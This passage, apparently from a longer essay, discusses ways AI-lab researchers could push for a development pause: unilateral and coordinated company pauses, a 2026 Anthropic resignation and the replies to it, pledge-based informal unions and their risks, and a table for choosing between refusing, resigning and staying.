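Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a better version, in which a frontier company announces that it has stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps its small capability experiments too. The company defines the pause around its own teams, which is far easier than agreeing on a definition with rivals. It moves people to safety work or products instead of dismissing them. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

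The company loses some time but keeps its staff, its customers and its ability to go back. Sam Altman said in July that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios, so the idea is closer to what executives think than it would have been a year earlier.

In an older design, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing*, the trigger is a failed test for dangerous capabilities. The company whose model failed pauses some of its work, and other developers pause similar work once they hear about it. A failed test is a clearer signal than a rival's intentions, but the stronger versions of the scheme need an agreement between competitors. Lawfare points out that a company pausing on its own raises little concern under American competition law, because it hasn't made an agreement with anyone.

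Irving argues that promising to pause if rivals do would be no easier for a company, because it would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what those rivals intend, which companies seldom do. This is a good point, but his own pause has the same problem when it ends, because the company has to decide whether a rival's half-measures count as following. A rival that expects the company to resume training in two months may also just wait.

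Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes something similar for a whole country. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China kept racing, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

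The idea would work less well for one researcher. She could stop capability research, move to safety work and say she will go back in a month unless twenty colleagues join her. But her manager could cover for her for a month, whereas a frontier company that stopped training would be news around the world. The company could also restart training whenever it liked, while she would need her manager to give her old role back, and if she had resigned, she probably couldn't return.

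It suits a group much better, because members of a pledge that takes effect at 120 signatures can act on a count of names instead of guessing what others intend. The group could also copy Irving's way out by agreeing that everyone returns if fewer than forty people have stopped work by the third day. More people would sign, because nobody would fear being one of six still refusing a month later. Managers would put all their effort into those three days, so the organisers would need to tell members each evening how many had stopped.

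### What Coxon's resignation achieved

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned in a seven-post thread. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He said OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

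Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put the audience for Coxon's thread at 100 million people within two days. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the thread had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI. Leike had been one of the leaders of OpenAI's safety research, while Coxon was an ordinary researcher. Views measure how often a post appeared on a screen rather than how many people read it, but the gap is still very large.

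Some of this was due to timing. The summer's break-ins had made the danger easier to believe, and Anthropic had mostly escaped this kind of criticism before. The Wall Street Journal also covered the resignation the same day, which suggests that Coxon had spoken to a reporter in advance.

The most useful result of Coxon's resignation may have been his colleagues' public replies. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, said Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger also admitted that the company has no plan yet for making superintelligence safe, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Samuel Marks, who leads another team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Both still worked at Anthropic, so critics couldn't dismiss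 them as former employees with a grudge. But they were responding to Coxon, and might well have said nothing in public that week if he hadn't resigned.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and published a plan to keep building. As paddo puts it, the disagreement was never about the facts. This limits how much a resignation can influence an employer. Coxon told the public something new, but Amodei already believed most of it. Managers who accept the danger and keep going because of their competitors need a different incentive more than another warning.

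At the end of November, in a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is a kind of conditional promise, but it has no defined trigger and nobody is assigned to judge whether the condition has been met.

The next person to resign may not get the same attention. After an earlier round of departures in February, Tech Brew (2026) doubted that employees who "gesture vaguely" at the danger would stop it. Coxon was more specific about the two companies, and he asked researchers still inside to "call for different conditions". He didn't say which conditions, but his request is closer to an informal union than to a mass resignation.

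Others have suggested that a researcher should openly refuse harmful work and make the company dismiss her. Dismissing her for refusing to make AI more powerful would probably embarrass the company more than her resignation would, and she would keep her salary until then. But managers can instead give her harmless work and wait until she makes a mistake. It is also easier for outsiders to check that someone has left than that she is still refusing tasks, and a researcher who stays can gradually talk herself into refusing fewer. Reassignment is less of a problem for a group, since a company can't find harmless work for a hundred of its researchers without slowing the development of its models.

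### How an informal union could backfire

The most cautious researchers might leave the most cautious company. If 200 of a company's 1,000 researchers are unusually cautious and half of them resign or are dismissed for refusing, progress slows by about 4% under the earlier model, with a = 0.4, until the company replaces them. The cautious share of researchers falls from 20% to 11% and may stay there. Nearly half of the first-day signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* worked at Anthropic, so a pledge would probably gain signatures fastest there, at the company where Alexander least wants disruption.

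Decker (2026), an economics writer, raises a related worry in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by an AI company. He is much less alarmed and sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years. But he thinks companies need a lead to have time for careful monitoring and delays, and that if the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

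The best protection is to choose the same modest condition at every company. If the careful company already meets it, only staff at the other companies have to stop work. The group can also keep safety work going during a stoppage by having safety researchers continue to monitor models and withhold only their approval of the untested release. Management would certainly notice the missing approval. US law would protect this no more than any other partial refusal.

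Employers might also stop hiring people who look likely to sign. Blacklists have worked in other industries. In 2009 Britain's data protection regulator seized secret files on more than 3,000 construction workers, which over 40 firms had used to vet recruits. Some workers were listed for raising safety concerns. American law forbids employers to reject candidates for union activity, but candidates rarely find out why they were rejected.

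There seems to be no public evidence of an AI company doing this. If Marks is right that senior people worry most, the policy would hurt a company by excluding many of the experienced researchers that companies compete for. A low-bar condition also helps, since signing it shows only that someone wants an outside test before a release. A less visible version, in which interviewers prefer people who are excited about speed, is harder to counter. Over five years, that preference could change a company more than any dismissal would.

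Organised staff could use their power for purposes other than safety. OpenAI's employees did this in 2023, when they threatened to leave unless Altman came back. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reported from internal messages in October that staff there still have influence without a union. Commenters on an older forum post, *Do you work at an AI lab?*, worried that a union would put salaries ahead of human survival. Formal unions elsewhere are not reliably cautious about AI either. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that many American unions see reasons to back the industry, despite predictions that it will destroy jobs.

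A pledge with one safety condition and a year's ban on new joint demands deals with most of the risk that members will use their collective power for other demands. They will still know each other afterwards, and a hundred people who have stopped work together once could do it again over bonuses. That risk seems tolerable because top researchers already get enormous pay by negotiating alone, and staff who want faster development have shown that they can organise without help.

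The last danger is that capability researchers move to a rival during a pause. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, an older forum post, explains why fear of this might keep a company from ever pausing. The people who train frontier models tend to have high status and long tenure, so they could turn the rest of the staff against a pause. If they left, they would take valuable knowledge to a company that was still training, and the careful company's pause would have sped up a less careful one.

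This matters more the longer a pause lasts. Few people would change jobs during an eleven-day pause like OpenAI's in September, but many would after three months with nothing interesting to do. The post suggests warning staff early, keeping an up-to-date plan for reorganising teams, and offering paid leave to anyone who is unhappy. A commenter adds that each employee could have a "pause role", a safety project they already know they would join. Another commenter points out that software companies reorganise all the time, and people who run servers or clean data could carry on much as before.

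Pay also affects whether staff would support a pause. Because staff hold shares, one commenter wants companies to pay mainly in money that would keep its value in a pause, and another wants them to buy shares back. Critics in the same thread reply that a paused company would be spending its savings on idle staff while newcomers elsewhere learned the same skills. Irving's version costs less, because staff who move to products still earn the company money. A group that asks for a pause as one of its conditions should also ask for a reorganisation plan, because otherwise its members' colleagues may become the main opponents of the pause.

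### Choosing a course

The table lists facts that should push a researcher one way or another. Few people will find all of theirs in one column.

| | Refuse with colleagues | Resign and speak out | Stay without conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Capability work that few others could take over | Work that seems wrong whatever tests the company runs | Safety work that would stop if she left |
| Employer | Could meet the condition cheaply but hasn't, or may drop it | Has clearly refused, or is no safer than its rivals | Already meets the condition and seems likely to keep doing so |
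| Colleagues | Dozens would join | Almost nobody would | Managers have changed a decision because of her |
| Information | Anyone can see a breach from outside | She has something new to say and may lawfully say it | Her concerns depend on secrets she can't share |
| Personal position | Could manage some weeks without pay | Has savings or another offer, and her shares have vested | Would have to leave the country if dismissed |

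The row about colleagues probably deserves the most weight, and it is also the one people are most likely to get wrong, because a researcher who has asked nobody tends to assume she is alone. She would learn more from ten private conversations than from another month of reading arguments about Plan C.

Researchers who stay can still speak publicly. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, published a long essay in March, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith 2026), and made clear that he spoke only for himself. Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs and reached a large audience in September. The weakness of staying is that it can go on indefinitely. In *Do you work at an AI lab?*, one commenter suggests that worried people stay, rather than make way for less worried ones, until many of them are ready to ask for a pause together. This is reasonable only if they do eventually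 ask. Someone who stays should write down now what would make her refuse or leave, set a date to review it, and give a copy to a friend who will bring it up.

Anyone considering resignation should read her contract before telling her manager. Until 2024, people leaving OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Anthropic has said, in a statement that appears in *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, that it won't enforce its old non-disparagement terms against people who raise safety concerns. Neither company's assurances cover trade secrets. She should also decide on one specific thing to ask for, and speak to a journalist before resigning if she wants public attention.

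Resigning gives up the chance to refuse from inside, so a researcher who is unsure and has even a few dozen willing colleagues should usually try refusing first. She can still resign later, and she will then have a better story to tell about what she asked for and how the company answered. The main exception is a researcher whose manager asks her to do something she thinks is seriously wrong. She should decline immediately, without waiting for enough colleagues to join her.
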